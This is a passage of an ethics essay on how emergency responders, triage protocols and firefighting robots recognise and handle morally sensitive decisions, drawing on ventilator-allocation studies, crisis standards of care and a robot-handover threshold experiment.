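The clinician may think hard about whether to send a team, but only for patients who got through the earlier steps. Those steps depend partly on how someone else described the emergency. If a heavy object falls on a man and knocks him over, the call-taker may record a fall and ask how far he fell, when the danger is that the object has crushed him. The hub may then see no reason in the line of text to open the call.

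Wilson and colleagues found that staff became more selective about which calls they opened as the workload rose. Staff can look at most of the list on a quiet day, but on a busy day it may contain 250 calls, with fewer than 50 visible on the screen at once. They might open a call on a quiet morning and pass over an identical one that evening. The ordinary ambulance service still deals with every call, so the second patient would lose only the chance of specialist care, but a few patients could die without it.

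The study does not describe these steps as value judgements, but the cut-off calculation applies to them. If 15 out of 2,000 callers need a team, about 132 callers do not need one for every caller who does. Opening a call at random is worthwhile if missing a patient who needs a team is more than 132 times as bad as wasting a few seconds, which it surely is on a quiet day. On a busy day, those seconds are taken from somebody else's call, so wasting them does more harm and *k* is smaller.

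The staff cannot easily check whether they have the balance right. They can find out when a team went out and gave no critical care, but that does not prove the decision was wrong, since the patient may have died before the team could act. Patients whom a team could have helped but never reached are much harder to find. A service that learns mainly from its visible mistakes may gradually become too reluctant to send teams, without anyone deciding that needless journeys matter more than missed patients.

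Wilson and colleagues wanted to know where an AI system could help. The clinicians doubted that an algorithm could apply clinical judgement to the decision to send a team, and preferred help choosing which calls to open. The researchers plan to display a simple score beside each call. This is a sensible place to start, because the information is already in one system and clinicians can easily check a sample of the scores. However, past records cannot show which calls staff should have opened, so the system would have to learn from clinicians' opinions of how much each call deserved attention. Their views about which mistakes are worse would then become part of the score.

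### Applying a value-laden rule routinely

A critic can accept that protocols contain value judgements and still deny that every emergency decision is morally sensitive. Choosing a coma score of 14 rather than 9 as the cut-off is morally sensitive because it determines how many severe cases a service will miss to avoid needless call-outs. Once that choice has been made, a paramedic who finds that a patient scores 12 and calls the trauma team only has to measure the score correctly and follow the rule. Her decision is routine, even though the patient's life may depend on it and the rule contains a value judgement.

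This reply seems right. Without it, the fourth view would be as overly broad as the view based on other people's welfare. She also has a good reason not to reconsider the cut-off each time, because if every paramedic used their own value of *k*, two patients with the same injuries could get different treatment depending on who answered the call.

But the critic has conceded that a routine decision can still involve a moral choice. The people who set the cut-off made that choice and should be able to defend it to the patients it excludes. If the Norwegian criteria miss an older man's head injury, his family can fairly ask why his age was not enough to call a trauma team. The answer "we followed the protocol" explains what the paramedic did, but not why the cut-off was set there. Rudner thought that scientists who make such choices without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically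 out of control". A trauma service could avoid this by stating how many needless call-outs it will accept to prevent one missed case, so that others can question the number.

The fourth view also has a drawback. If the moral choice lies in the policy, a responder cannot use the view to identify which of her own decisions call for moral judgement. It is more useful to the people who write and review protocols.

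The critic's reply also applies only when there is a rule and the responder follows it. In the Norwegian study, trauma teams met 450 patients whose records showed that they satisfied none of the criteria. Some of the records may have been incomplete, but in other cases the crew had relied on its own judgement. Only 11 of the 450 were severely injured, so these crews were accepting about 40 needless call-outs for each severe case they found. The Welsh dispatchers have no fixed threshold for opening a call, so they have to weigh the trade-off themselves, and they may weigh it differently from one hour to the next.

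## Whether rules made in advance can make hard cases routine

A Norwegian paramedic who follows the trauma criteria can leave the moral choice to the people who wrote them. If the hospital in case B had a rule for choosing between two dying patients, the doctor could perhaps do the same, and her decision would be as routine as the paramedic's.

The four views give different answers. If a decision is morally sensitive because of what is at stake, a rule cannot change that, since one of the patients will still die. If it is sensitive because obligations conflict, a rule can settle which obligation comes first, although the doctor may still owe something to the patient she turns away. Someone who thinks in terms of claims will add that the rule does not remove this patient's claim. If protocols contain hidden value judgements, as the fourth view holds, the doctor's decision may become routine.

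### Memorial Medical Center after Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005, doctors at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to decide whom to evacuate first without an agreed rule. Floods after Hurricane Katrina had cut off the hospital, which held more than 200 patients. The power failed, the wards became dangerously hot, and boats and helicopters could take only a few people at a time.

Sheri Fink (2009), a journalist with a medical degree, reconstructed the doctors' decisions in *The Deadly Choices at Memorial*. The doctors first gave priority to newborn babies, pregnant women and critically ill adults, and agreed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should leave last. Later they sorted the remaining patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk would go first, then those who needed more help, and finally the very ill and anyone with a do-not-resuscitate order. Within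 about two days, the doctors had gone from giving gravely ill patients priority to placing them last.

Planners could defend either sequence, since one helps the people in most danger and the other may get more people out. Using do-not-resuscitate orders to decide who goes last is much harder to defend. A patient who has refused CPR if her heart stops has not agreed to wait behind everyone else, and she had no reason to expect that doctors would read her order that way.

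Searchers later found 45 bodies in the hospital. In 2006 state agents arrested a doctor and two nurses on suspicion of killing four patients with injections of morphine and a sedative. A grand jury declined to indict the doctor in 2007, and she has said she only wanted to relieve the patients' suffering.

If the hospital had published beforehand the order in which it would evacuate patients, a patient or a lawyer might have noticed the problem with do-not-resuscitate orders. But a rule could not have supplied helicopters or settled whether the injections were justified. A single disaster also cannot show that staff would have done better with a rule.

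### The case for deciding beforehand

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways of understanding a rule. On the "summary" conception, a rule reports how similar cases have usually come out, and anyone who thinks the present case is different may decide it afresh. On the "practice" conception, rules define an activity. A batter in baseball cannot get a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best on the whole. People can argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but that is an argument for changing the rules, which a batter cannot do while at bat.

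A triage officer who saw her rules as a practice would justify her decisions by the rules and would not ask whether a particular patient deserved an exception. The planners would justify the rules by their results.

The comparison with baseball is imperfect because a doctor can connect a patient to a ventilator whether or not a triage system exists, whereas nobody can strike out without the game. She can therefore always ask what she would do without the system. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that keeping a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good is "rule-worship". The best reply for triage is that an officer is tired, sees a few patients at a time and does not know who will arrive tomorrow, so many of the exceptions that seem justified to her will be mistakes. This is a factual claim about people under pressure, and evidence could show that it is wrong.

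A rule also needs authority. Reasonable people disagree about how to ration care, and in the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what could make a decision legitimate despite that disagreement. Under their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", decision-makers must publish the decision and their reasons, and the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to appeal, and to get the policy revised when new evidence or arguments appear. Someone must also make sure that these conditions are met.

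Some pandemic planners tried to work this way. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a technical team that took a draft through two rounds of consultation. The draft included proposals for appeals, documentation and enforcement as well as for ranking patients. Appeals are the hardest condition to meet in an emergency because a patient who will die within minutes cannot wait for a hearing. The family may only be able to challenge the rule beforehand or ask for a review afterwards.

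### How rules fail

Aristotle observed that laws are general and that no general statement gets every case right. Sometimes a rule doesn't cover a case at all. New York State's ventilator guidelines rank patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which assigns up to four points for each of six organ systems. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied the published guidelines to real records and found no category for a patient who scored exactly 7.

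Other rules can be applied only by someone who uses their own judgement. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, tried to turn several protocols into instructions for a computer but could not convert every criterion. One they could not convert was New York's exclusion of patients with "any other" condition that would kill them almost immediately despite aggressive treatment. Doctors at the bedside could apply this criterion, but they might disagree about which patients it excludes.

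Even a complete rule can mislead people who lack the skill to use it. *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, a conference paper on burns, discusses tables that predict a patient's risk of death from age and the size of the burn. Doctors who do not specialise in burns tend to overestimate the size, and therefore the risk of death. This error involves no moral disagreement, and the remedy is better training or advice from a specialist by telephone.

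The more serious objection is that a rule may omit something morally important or require two things that conflict. For example, a hospital might promise to save as many lives as possible and to ignore patients' ages, then find that age is one of the best predictors of survival.

### Crisis standards of care

American planners have tried to deal with these problems through "crisis standards of care", guidelines written before a disaster for giving the best possible care when there is not enough to give everyone the usual care. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), a toolkit for planners, sets out three levels.

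| Level | Space, staff and supplies | Care that patients receive | What changes for a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | As in daily practice | The usual standard | Nothing |
| Contingency | Different from daily practice | Functionally equivalent to the usual standard | She may work in unfamiliar rooms or with substitute equipment, but aims at the usual result for each patient |
| Crisis | Different from the usual standard of care | The best possible in the circumstances | She may have to withhold treatment that a patient would normally get, because planners now allocate resources for the community |

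Hospitals move between levels at "triggers", the points at which they must change how they deliver care. They watch indicators, such as the number of free beds, that predict a change in demand or supply. At the "crisis care trigger", the aim of allocation shifts from the individual to the community. Triggers also apply in reverse, as the hospital returns to normal.

A number is an attractive trigger because everyone can recognise it. The Institute of Medicine gives the easy example of a single case of anthrax. There is no such obvious threshold for several cases of diarrhoea in a town, so a plan has to name who receives the information, who analyses it and who decides.

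Even numerical triggers vary greatly. In simulating a New York hospital system with 263 ventilators, Walsh and colleagues counted a crisis as starting when 95 per cent of the ventilators (250) were in use and ending after two consecutive days of surplus. According to *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, planners in Ontario and Quebec intended their protocols for use when demand reached at least 200 per cent of surge capacity. The figures measure different things, but a patient could lose the ordinary entitlement to a ventilator much earlier under one than the other.

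The crisis care trigger is probably the clearest line anyone has drawn around decisions that routine medicine cannot settle. It best fits the view based on competing claims, because it marks the point at which planners expect to refuse some people help instead of delaying it. But it describes the state of a hospital or region, not a type of decision. Case B could happen on a normal day in a small hospital with one free ventilator and a closed road, and the doctor would have no crisis rule to follow. Even in a declared crisis, most of what nurses and doctors do remains routine.

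When COVID-19 arrived, many American states had not clearly defined when crisis standards would apply. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, examined 31 state plans for crisis standards and found clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility in 16. Twenty-one provided for continuing engagement with the community and with clinicians, which Daniels and Sabin would presumably want in all of them. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found that only 26 states had public guidance on allocating ventilators.

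Responders outside hospitals seem to have less guidance. *Ethical Decision Making in Disaster and Emergency Management* (Cuthbertson and Penney, 2023) searched two decades of publications for ethical guidance in disasters. It screened 1,786 items, kept 33 and rated only two of those as high-quality evidence. Most of the 33 concerned health care, followed by humanitarian aid, where workers have explicit principles such as impartiality and neutrality. The review found little on ethical frameworks for fire services, police or the military. It may have missed internal manuals, and fire chiefs do have published rules about risk, but nothing in the review suggests that the commander in case C has an equivalent of the crisis standards.

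### The same patients under different protocols

If rules made hard cases routine, as a coma score does, we might expect careful planners to write similar rules. Wunsch and colleagues tested this with the records of 40,439 admissions to American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015 in which the patient needed a ventilator. They asked which patients would have had the lowest priority under New York's guidelines and under a framework by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo.

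New York's guidelines put 3,612 admissions in the lowest priority category and White and Lo's put 1,738 there, but only 655 were in both groups. That is 14 per cent of the 4,695 admissions that were lowest under at least one set of guidelines. Agreement between the two sets, measured by kappa, was 0.20, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. More than 2,000 patients had the lowest priority under one set and the highest under the other.

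Neither group of planners had necessarily made a mistake. New York's planners aimed to save patients who would survive the immediate illness, while White and Lo also gave weight to longer-term survival. The comparison has limits, since the patients predated COVID-19, the researchers had to approximate some diagnoses, and White and Lo later revised their framework. But the disagreement is too large to come from a few borderline patients. All these patients had received ventilators, and 39 per cent of New York's lowest group and 56 per cent of White and Lo's survived to leave hospital.

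Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, compared the results of different protocols. They used 3,707 pandemic admissions to hospitals around Rochester, New York, to simulate a shortage in which half the patients could have a ventilator and the rest died. The table gives the number of additional survivors per 1,000 patients, compared with choosing everyone by lottery.

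| Protocol | What determines priority | Additional survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Age, in ten-year bands | 29.1 |
| Colorado, 2020 | SOFA bands, other illnesses and age | 26.3 |
| Pure SOFA | Exact SOFA score | 16.7 |
| New York, 2015 | Three SOFA bands | 13.1 |
| Maryland, 2021 | Four SOFA bands and severe other illness | 8.5 |

The two protocols that took account of age saved the most lives, so the promise to save the most lives conflicted with the promise to ignore age among these patients. Protocols that saved more lives also tended to produce larger racial differences in the number of lives saved. The researchers found no conflict between saving lives and saving years of life, although many ethicists had assumed there was one.

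New York's rule often left patients tied. In the Rochester data, 86 per cent of patients fell into the top band, 10 per cent into the middle and 4 per cent into the lowest. Two patients picked at random would therefore be in the same band about three times out of four (0.86² + 0.10² + 0.04² ≈ 0.75), and the choice between them would then depend on a lottery.

Case B would probably be one of these ties. Suppose again that the patients are the 66-year-old nurse and the 30-year-old van driver. If only their lungs are failing, neither can score more than 4, so both are in New York's top band and the staff draw lots. The doctor no longer has to weigh the nurse's better chances against the driver's youth, because whoever set the bands has already decided that neither will count. Under a rule based on age bands, the driver would get the ventilator without a draw.

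In a smaller exercise, *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six protocols from the spring of 2020 to nine invented patients, with three ventilators available.

| Protocol | Who gets the three ventilators |
|---|---|
| American College of Chest Physicians (Maryland) | A pregnant woman of 27, a firefighter of 28, a man of 40 with metastatic cancer |
| University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | The firefighter, a man of 50 with high blood pressure, a man of 92 with dementia |
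| Baptist Health (Florida) | The same three as Pittsburgh |
| New York | The firefighter, the man of 92, a man of 57 with late-stage multiple sclerosis |
| California | The firefighter, the pregnant woman, a nurse of 45 with severe organ failure |
| Nebraska | Five patients qualify, with no method for choosing among them |

Sohmer and colleagues report identical results for Pittsburgh and Florida, although they write that no two protocols gave the same result. They also report that New York broke ties by order of arrival, whereas Herington and colleagues simulated a lottery, so even researchers with plenty of time can read the same guideline differently. A comparison of nine invented patients cannot show how often protocols would disagree in practice, but it does show how much a decision can depend on the hospital.

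Sohmer and colleagues want a single federal standard, which would treat patients in different states alike but would not prove that the standard was right. Daniels and Sabin could accept different rules in different places, as long as the people in each place had adopted theirs fairly. A patient refused a ventilator in one state may find this hard to accept if he would have received one in a neighboring state.

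### What triage teams do with a rule

Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied people applying a protocol to individual patients. Between December 2020 and February 2021, 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington State took part in 12 simulations. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with experience in ethics. After an hour of instruction, the team spent 90 minutes reading short anonymous files and sorting patients into five categories by their chance of surviving to leave hospital. The researchers observed the sessions and interviewed 21 participants.

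Several participants thought the planners had already dealt with the ethical questions and left the teams a mainly clinical task. One intensive care doctor found the ethicist almost superfluous during the exercise. Another was reassured that the team only estimated survival, as doctors do every day, and that ventilators were allocated at the next step. The planners had divided a morally sensitive decision into parts, and these participants found their own part routine.

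Others could not separate their part from its consequences. Some raised or lowered a patient's category because of pregnancy, or because the patient would need a ventilator for a long time, although the category was supposed to reflect only survival. Participants also described choosing the more hopeful category when in doubt. If every team did this, more patients would share the top categories and more decisions would depend on a tie-break, even though the choice seems kind to the individual patient.

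Planners can write pregnancy into a rule, and Sohmer and colleagues found that the Maryland and California protocols already gave pregnant patients extra priority. The adjustments for pregnancy therefore don't show that no rule can replace judgement. The Washington teams may have found a gap that a longer rule would fill. Without such a rule, a pregnant patient's chances could depend on which team reads her file.

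In a Dutch simulation reported in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, eight teams from four hospitals sorted fictitious patients and mostly followed the national guidelines. Some teams, however, added their own considerations, partly to avoid ranking patients by age group. A longer rule would not have helped, because the guidelines already included age group as a criterion and these teams were avoiding it.

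Practice also made the Washington teams work faster and more abstractly. One emergency doctor described the later decisions as "clearer, but also colder", and some participants worried about becoming robotic. Their discomfort doesn't show that the later decisions were worse, and the early discussions had included anecdotes about healthy 80-year-olds the participants happened to know.

The interviews show what people thought they were doing, but not how often they departed from the protocol or whether they would do so with real patients. Most participants were experienced volunteers, who may have been more comfortable with triage than their colleagues.

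### Whether doctors want guidelines or discretion

Italy had a public dispute over how much to leave to doctors. In March 2020 the national society of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors published recommendations that allowed for an age limit on admission to intensive care. The National Bioethics Committee answered in April that doctors should decide on clinical grounds, with age as only one part of the assessment. Maurizio Mori, a philosopher on the committee, wrote a minority report.

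Camporesi and Mori (2021), in *Ethicists, doctors and triage decisions*, present this as a conflict between two views of who should make triage decisions and how best to support the doctors. They separate the factual question of whether doctors would rather not rely on their clinical judgement alone from the question of what guidelines should contain and who has the authority to write them. Mori's account is not neutral, since his minority report makes him a party to the dispute, but the distinction is useful because patients could object to a particular rule even if every doctor wanted one.

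The Washington interviews suggest that doctors want both a protocol and room for their own judgment. One was glad to have "something handed off" and could not imagine working out who should get what. Some disagreed with parts of the protocol but thought they should follow it anyway for consistency. Yet an emergency doctor disliked breaking ties at random and wanted humans to make such an important decision. Another said that having wrestled with a case would help her sleep.

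Much of the discretion they wanted was clinical. Intensive care doctors missed being able to see the patient, because they often learned more from a glance through the window than from the numbers. A hospital can give doctors this discretion without letting them choose the principle for allocating ventilators. Two doctors could judge for themselves whether a patient will survive, and still both have to give the ventilator to whoever is more likely to live. Letting each doctor also decide whether to favour younger patients would be a much larger concession and harder to justify to patients.

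Leaving everything to discretion is also hard on staff. Cuthbertson and Penney cite Boin and Nieuwenburg's work on overwhelming crises, in which a lack of guidance can harm responders as well as the people who need help. The doctors at Memorial had complete discretion over the order of evacuation, and some of them spent years defending what they did.

### What rules leave open

A rule made in advance can settle which facts about a patient count, who assesses them and what happens in a tie. With such a rule, the doctor in case B can make a routine decision and give the other patient's family a reason that does not depend on her feelings about either patient. She still has obligations to that patient after following the rule. One Washington participant could accept withholding a ventilator only if somebody was going to provide palliative care, and thought the team's task was incomplete without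 knowing that.

Rules help least when staff cannot tell whether a rule applies, or when they believe that following it would wrong the patient. To find out how common these situations are, researchers could give the same files to many separate teams, some with a protocol and some without, and measure how often the teams agreed. They could also record every departure from the protocol and ask the people who wrote it, and members of the public, whether they accepted the reason. If most departures resembled the adjustments for pregnancy, planners should add them to the rule. If most reflected prejudice or fatigue, planners should allow fewer exceptions. If the reasons were good but too varied to write down, the case for discretion would be much stronger.

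Better simulations could estimate the effects of reassessing patients after they have been given ventilators. Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation with 2,365 patients from New York's first wave and eight ways of allocating ventilators, some of which include daily reassessment, but they have not yet published the outcomes. Reassessment matters because it can mean disconnecting a patient who is already on a ventilator. When Wunsch and colleagues applied New York's rules to patients who were still in intensive care after 120 hours and had not yet been given low priority, 28 per cent dropped into the lowest category. A simulation can estimate how many lives such withdrawals would save, but planners would still have to decide whether taking a ventilator away is worse than never providing it.

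## How a person or a machine can recognise a morally sensitive decision

A doctor following a rule needs to notice when a patient falls outside it, and a firefighting robot can pass moral decisions to a human only if its program can identify them. There are at least four ways to recognise such decisions, and each fits some views of what makes a decision morally sensitive better than others.

| Method | Sign that a decision is morally sensitive | View it fits best |
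|---|---|---|
| Expert list | It has features that experts named beforehand | Other people's welfare or rights are at stake |
| Predicted ratings | People would probably give it a high rating for moral sensitivity | The same view, with sensitivity as a matter of degree |
| Expert disagreement | Trusted experts would choose differently | Obligations conflict |
| Change of principle | The best option changes when the ethical principle changes | People have competing claims, or a protocol hides a value judgement |

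### Lists of features chosen by experts

The simplest method is to ask experienced people what to look for. Verhagen and colleagues started this way when they built the simulated firefighting robots for their 2025 experiment. They asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam, whose brigade already uses a remote-controlled robot, which features mattered most in four decisions:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to containing the fire
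- whether to put out a fire or evacuate people first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone

For the last of these decisions, case C, the list contained the fire's estimated duration, the time until the building might collapse, the victim's distance from the source of the fire, and whether the temperature was high enough for materials in the building to ignite by themselves.

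A commander can go through a list of four features in seconds, and a colleague can check afterwards that he did. But a list covers only what its writers thought of. This one omits how many firefighters would go in and the victim's chance of surviving, although both affect whether the commander may order the rescue. It also omits victims who refuse to leave. The firefighters may have been thinking more about tactics than morality, since a feature can be vital to fighting a fire well without raising a moral question.

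A list also doesn't specify how to combine its features. From the list alone, a person or a machine can't tell whether a very hot building that will stand for an hour calls for more moral judgement than a cooler one that will fall in ten minutes.

### Predicting how people would rate a decision

To combine the features, Verhagen and colleagues wrote two versions of each decision, with different values for some of the features. They asked 54 other people to rate how morally sensitive each situation was, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). The raters then described what would have changed their answer. For example, someone who had rated a situation below 2 had to say when they would have rated it above 4. Raters also said how comfortable they would be if the robot made the decision.

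This produced 1,153 data points. Eight ratings from each of 54 people would make only 432, so most of the data presumably came from the changes that raters described.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the data for each decision. This formula starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature. The result is a sensitivity score, which predicts how people would judge the situation's moral sensitivity. In the table, *R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse.

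| Decision | Baseline | Victims | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching or contain the fire | 0.37 | + 3.74 if the number is unknown, + 4.63 for one, + 4.65 for several | + 0.002*R*; + 0.39 if nobody has found the source of the fire |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | 2.20 | + 0.31 for each victim | − 0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed, − 2.22 if slowly; + 1.73 if nobody has found the source |
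| Send firefighters to find the source | 3.58 | + 2.27 if unclear, + 3.76 for one, + 3.26 for several | − 0.020*R*; − 0.61 if hotter than the safety limit, − 1.48 if cooler |
| Send firefighters to rescue a victim | 6.47 | Not included | − 0.050*R*; − 1.91 if cooler than the safety limit; − 0.48 if the victim is near the source |

Fire duration was on the list for all four decisions, but Verhagen and colleagues left it out of every formula because it did not significantly predict the ratings. A feature that matters to experts may make little difference to how morally sensitive other people find a decision.

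In the third formula, the score is highest when the building's temperature is close to the safety limit, and lower when it is clearly below or above the limit. One explanation is that firefighters obviously should not enter a building that is far too hot, so the decision is easier even though the danger is greater. If so, the raters were responding to how hard the choice was as well as to what was at stake.

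The rescue formula, written out, is:

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91 (if cooler than the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

Suppose the building may collapse in 30 minutes, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source. Neither of the last two terms applies, so *M* = 6.47 − (0.050 × 30) = 4.97.

The robot compares this score with its handover threshold, the score above which it passes a decision to a human. With a threshold of 3.5, it hands this rescue over, but with a threshold of 5.0 it decides for itself whether to send in the firefighters. A minute later, with 29 minutes left, the score is 5.02 and the robot would hand over the decision at either threshold.

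The same formula gives the point at which each threshold would trigger a handover in other conditions. The middle column uses a threshold of 4.2, which the researchers calculated but did not give to either robot.

| Situation | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.2 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot building, distant victim | Under about 59 minutes to collapse | Under about 45 | Under about 29 |
| Hot building, victim near the source | Under about 50 | Under about 36 | Under about 20 |
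| Cooler building, distant victim | Under about 21 | Under about 7 | Never |
| Cooler building, victim near the source | Under about 12 | Never | Never |

The "never" in the last column is alarming. It means that a robot with a threshold of 5.0 would decide by itself whether to send people into a cooler building that might fall in one minute, which hardly anyone would call a routine decision.

The survey may explain this result. Both versions of the rescue situation put the collapse 30 minutes away, so the effect of each minute in the formula seems to come entirely from changes that raters suggested. Nobody had to rate a building that was about to collapse. The formula was good enough for its purpose, an experiment about how people work with robots, but a real fire service would need ratings of the extreme cases before relying on it.

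### Where the threshold of 4.2 came from

Raters scored their comfort with a robot's decision from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Comfort fell as moral sensitivity rose, and a regression line through the answers crossed zero at a sensitivity of 4.2, which Verhagen and colleagues treated as the appropriate threshold. They set thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0, roughly the same distance below and above it, to create one robot that handed over many decisions and one that handed over few.

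The figure of 4.2 therefore marks where people, on average, stop being comfortable with a robot in charge. That point depends on what they think of robots as well as on the decision. If robots became more reliable, people might accept them at a score of 5, although the commander in case C would still face the same choice between risks. Some raters were also uncomfortable at scores well below the average. Verhagen and colleagues accept that the threshold is subjective, because there is no objective standard for when a decision should go to a human.

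Still, a threshold based on 54 people's answers is better than one an engineer picked alone. A fire service could repeat the survey with its own crews and with the people they protect to see whether the two groups would choose the same threshold.

### One victim or several

In the formula for choosing between searching and containing the fire, one victim adds 4.63 to the score and several add only 4.65. With nobody in the building, the score cannot go much above 1, even if the collapse is 150 minutes away and nobody has found the source of the fire. With one known victim, the score is above 5.0, so both robots would hand over the decision.

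The other formulas do not show a consistent effect of the number of victims either. When the decision is whether to send firefighters to find the source, the score is half a point lower with several victims than with one. When it is whether to extinguish or evacuate first, each additional victim adds about a third of a point. The raters seem to have cared much more about whether anyone was in danger than about how many people were.

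This fits the idea that one person's claim is enough to make a decision morally sensitive. It fits less well with Jones's theory, in which greater total harm makes an issue more intense.

The raters did not say whom they would save, so the result does not support Taurek, who denied that a rescuer must save the larger group. Someone could think that one trapped person already makes a decision roughly as sensitive as it can be, and still be certain that a crew should rescue five people before one.

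The survey's design may also explain why the figures for one victim and several victims are nearly equal. For the decision whether to keep searching or contain the fire, raters saw only situations with nobody in the building or an unclear number of people. That formula's figures for one victim and several victims therefore seem to come from the raters' own suggestions, many of which answered the question of when a rating would rise above 4. A rater who wrote "if there were one victim" and another who wrote "if there were several" would both have described a situation above 4, even if the second would have given a higher number had anyone asked.

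A better survey could establish what people think, but it could not prove an ethical view. In 1943, American army doctors might well have rated the decision about who received the first penicillin as low in moral sensitivity, but that would not have made it purely medical. Ratings are still useful for predicting which decisions people will want a human to make. A large gap between the public's ratings and a fire service's practice would also be a good reason to re-examine the practice.

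### What the kidney interviews add

Each fire formula assumes that a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined whether people judge this way. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant discussed which facts about a patient mattered, then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The descriptions covered the years of life a patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

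Ten of the 20 participants weighed factors non-linearly, for example by using cut-offs. Some thought time on the waiting list began to matter only after about five years, because they knew patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others counted dependants only if they were young. One participant treated one dependant and two as equivalent because the suffering would be "enormous in both situations". Similarly, the fire survey's scores for one victim and several were almost identical.

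Most participants said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the results was close to what they did, but they could not say what the weights were. Four changed their minds during the interview. One said that working hours should not matter, then found himself using them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant.

A linear formula can predict many people's answers without copying how they reach them, but it is likely to fail at the cut-offs, which may be where a robot most needs to be right. If a commander thinks that a rescue with less than ten minutes to collapse is a different kind of case from any other, a formula that adds 0.05 for each minute will not capture his view. Averaging many people's answers hides such cut-offs even more, since each person may put them in a different place.

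The interviews were about allocating kidneys, which hospitals can do outside an emergency, and participants chose between patients instead of rating how morally sensitive the choice was. Twenty people are also too few to estimate how common each way of thinking is, but enough to show that some people's reasoning does not fit the formulas.

### Disagreement among trusted experts

The United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on programs that could make triage decisions without a human. The announcement of that research, the Defense Sciences Office's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines a decision as difficult when trusted decision-makers frequently disagree about it, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, limited resources and conflicting values create serious problems.

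DARPA needed such a definition because engineers usually test a program against answers that people agree on. Engineers can check whether software recognises a dog in a photograph because everyone can see the dog. But if experienced medics disagree about which of two casualties to treat first, engineers have no agreed answer to check against.

Disagreement is clearly a better way to recognise a moral decision than stakes. Competent responders would all give CPR in case A, so that decision does not count as difficult, however much depends on it, but they might well disagree about the burning building. Jones's factor of social consensus would rank the two cases in the opposite order.

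Disagreement also comes in degrees. If ten doctors read the same file and split five to five, 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, compared with only nine pairs if they split nine to one. A hospital could collect such figures for many past cases and use them to predict how much doctors would disagree about a new one. A responder on her own can make a rougher estimate by asking whether a colleague she respects would do something else.

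People can also be inconsistent in their own choices. In a study by Boerstler and colleagues, many participants chose differently when they saw the same pair of patients again. Participants tended to be less consistent about the pairs they found harder. Keswani and colleagues later took two of their three pairs from this study, and the people they interviewed split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

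The main weakness of this method is that experts also disagree for non-moral reasons. The Defense Sciences Office lists several sources of difficulty, including too much or too little information, uncertainty about an action's consequences, uncertainty about how to value the possible outcomes, and conflicts between core values. Only the last two are plainly moral. Two doctors may disagree about a burned patient only because one has overestimated the size of the burn.

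One way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values is to give all the experts the same facts, have a specialist correct any mistakes, and ask them again. Any disagreement that disappears was about the facts. What remains is more likely to be about values, although experts can still disagree about probabilities when the evidence is poor.

A test based on disagreement can miss a morally sensitive decision when experts agree. The doctors at Memorial Medical Center agreed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should leave last. That decision was hard to defend, but the test would have classed it as routine. Experts who share a profession may overlook the same things, so a hospital using this method should also ask patients' representatives, disabled people and staff from other professions.

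DARPA's definition also combines two claims, that trusted people disagree and that there is no right answer. The first can be true without the second, because some of those people may have missed the right answer. This hardly matters for recognising a morally sensitive decision, since a responder who cannot tell which expert is right still has to use her own judgement. The distinction matters more when someone concludes from the disagreement that every answer is equally good.

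### Checking whether the answer changes with the principle

In the fourth method, the responder or machine works out what to do under several ethical principles and checks whether the answer stays the same. This does not need a panel of experts. The example below illustrates the method with invented figures.

Two patients, Anna and Ben, need the only ventilator, and either will die without it.

| | Anna | Ben |
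|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with the ventilator | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Years of life if the patient survives | 5 | 40 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected life-years saved | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |

Saving the most lives favours Anna, while saving the most life-years favours Ben. The answer depends on the principle, so the test marks the decision as morally sensitive. If Anna could expect to live for more than 30 years, both principles would favour her (0.8 × 30 = 24), and the test would no longer mark the decision as morally sensitive.

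The result also depends on which principles the tester admits. Suppose that Ben is the younger patient.

| Principles admitted | Who gets the ventilator | Does the test mark the decision as sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Anna | No |
| Most life-years | Ben | No |
| Most life-years and youngest first | Ben under both | No |
| Most lives and most life-years | Anna under one, Ben under the other | Yes |

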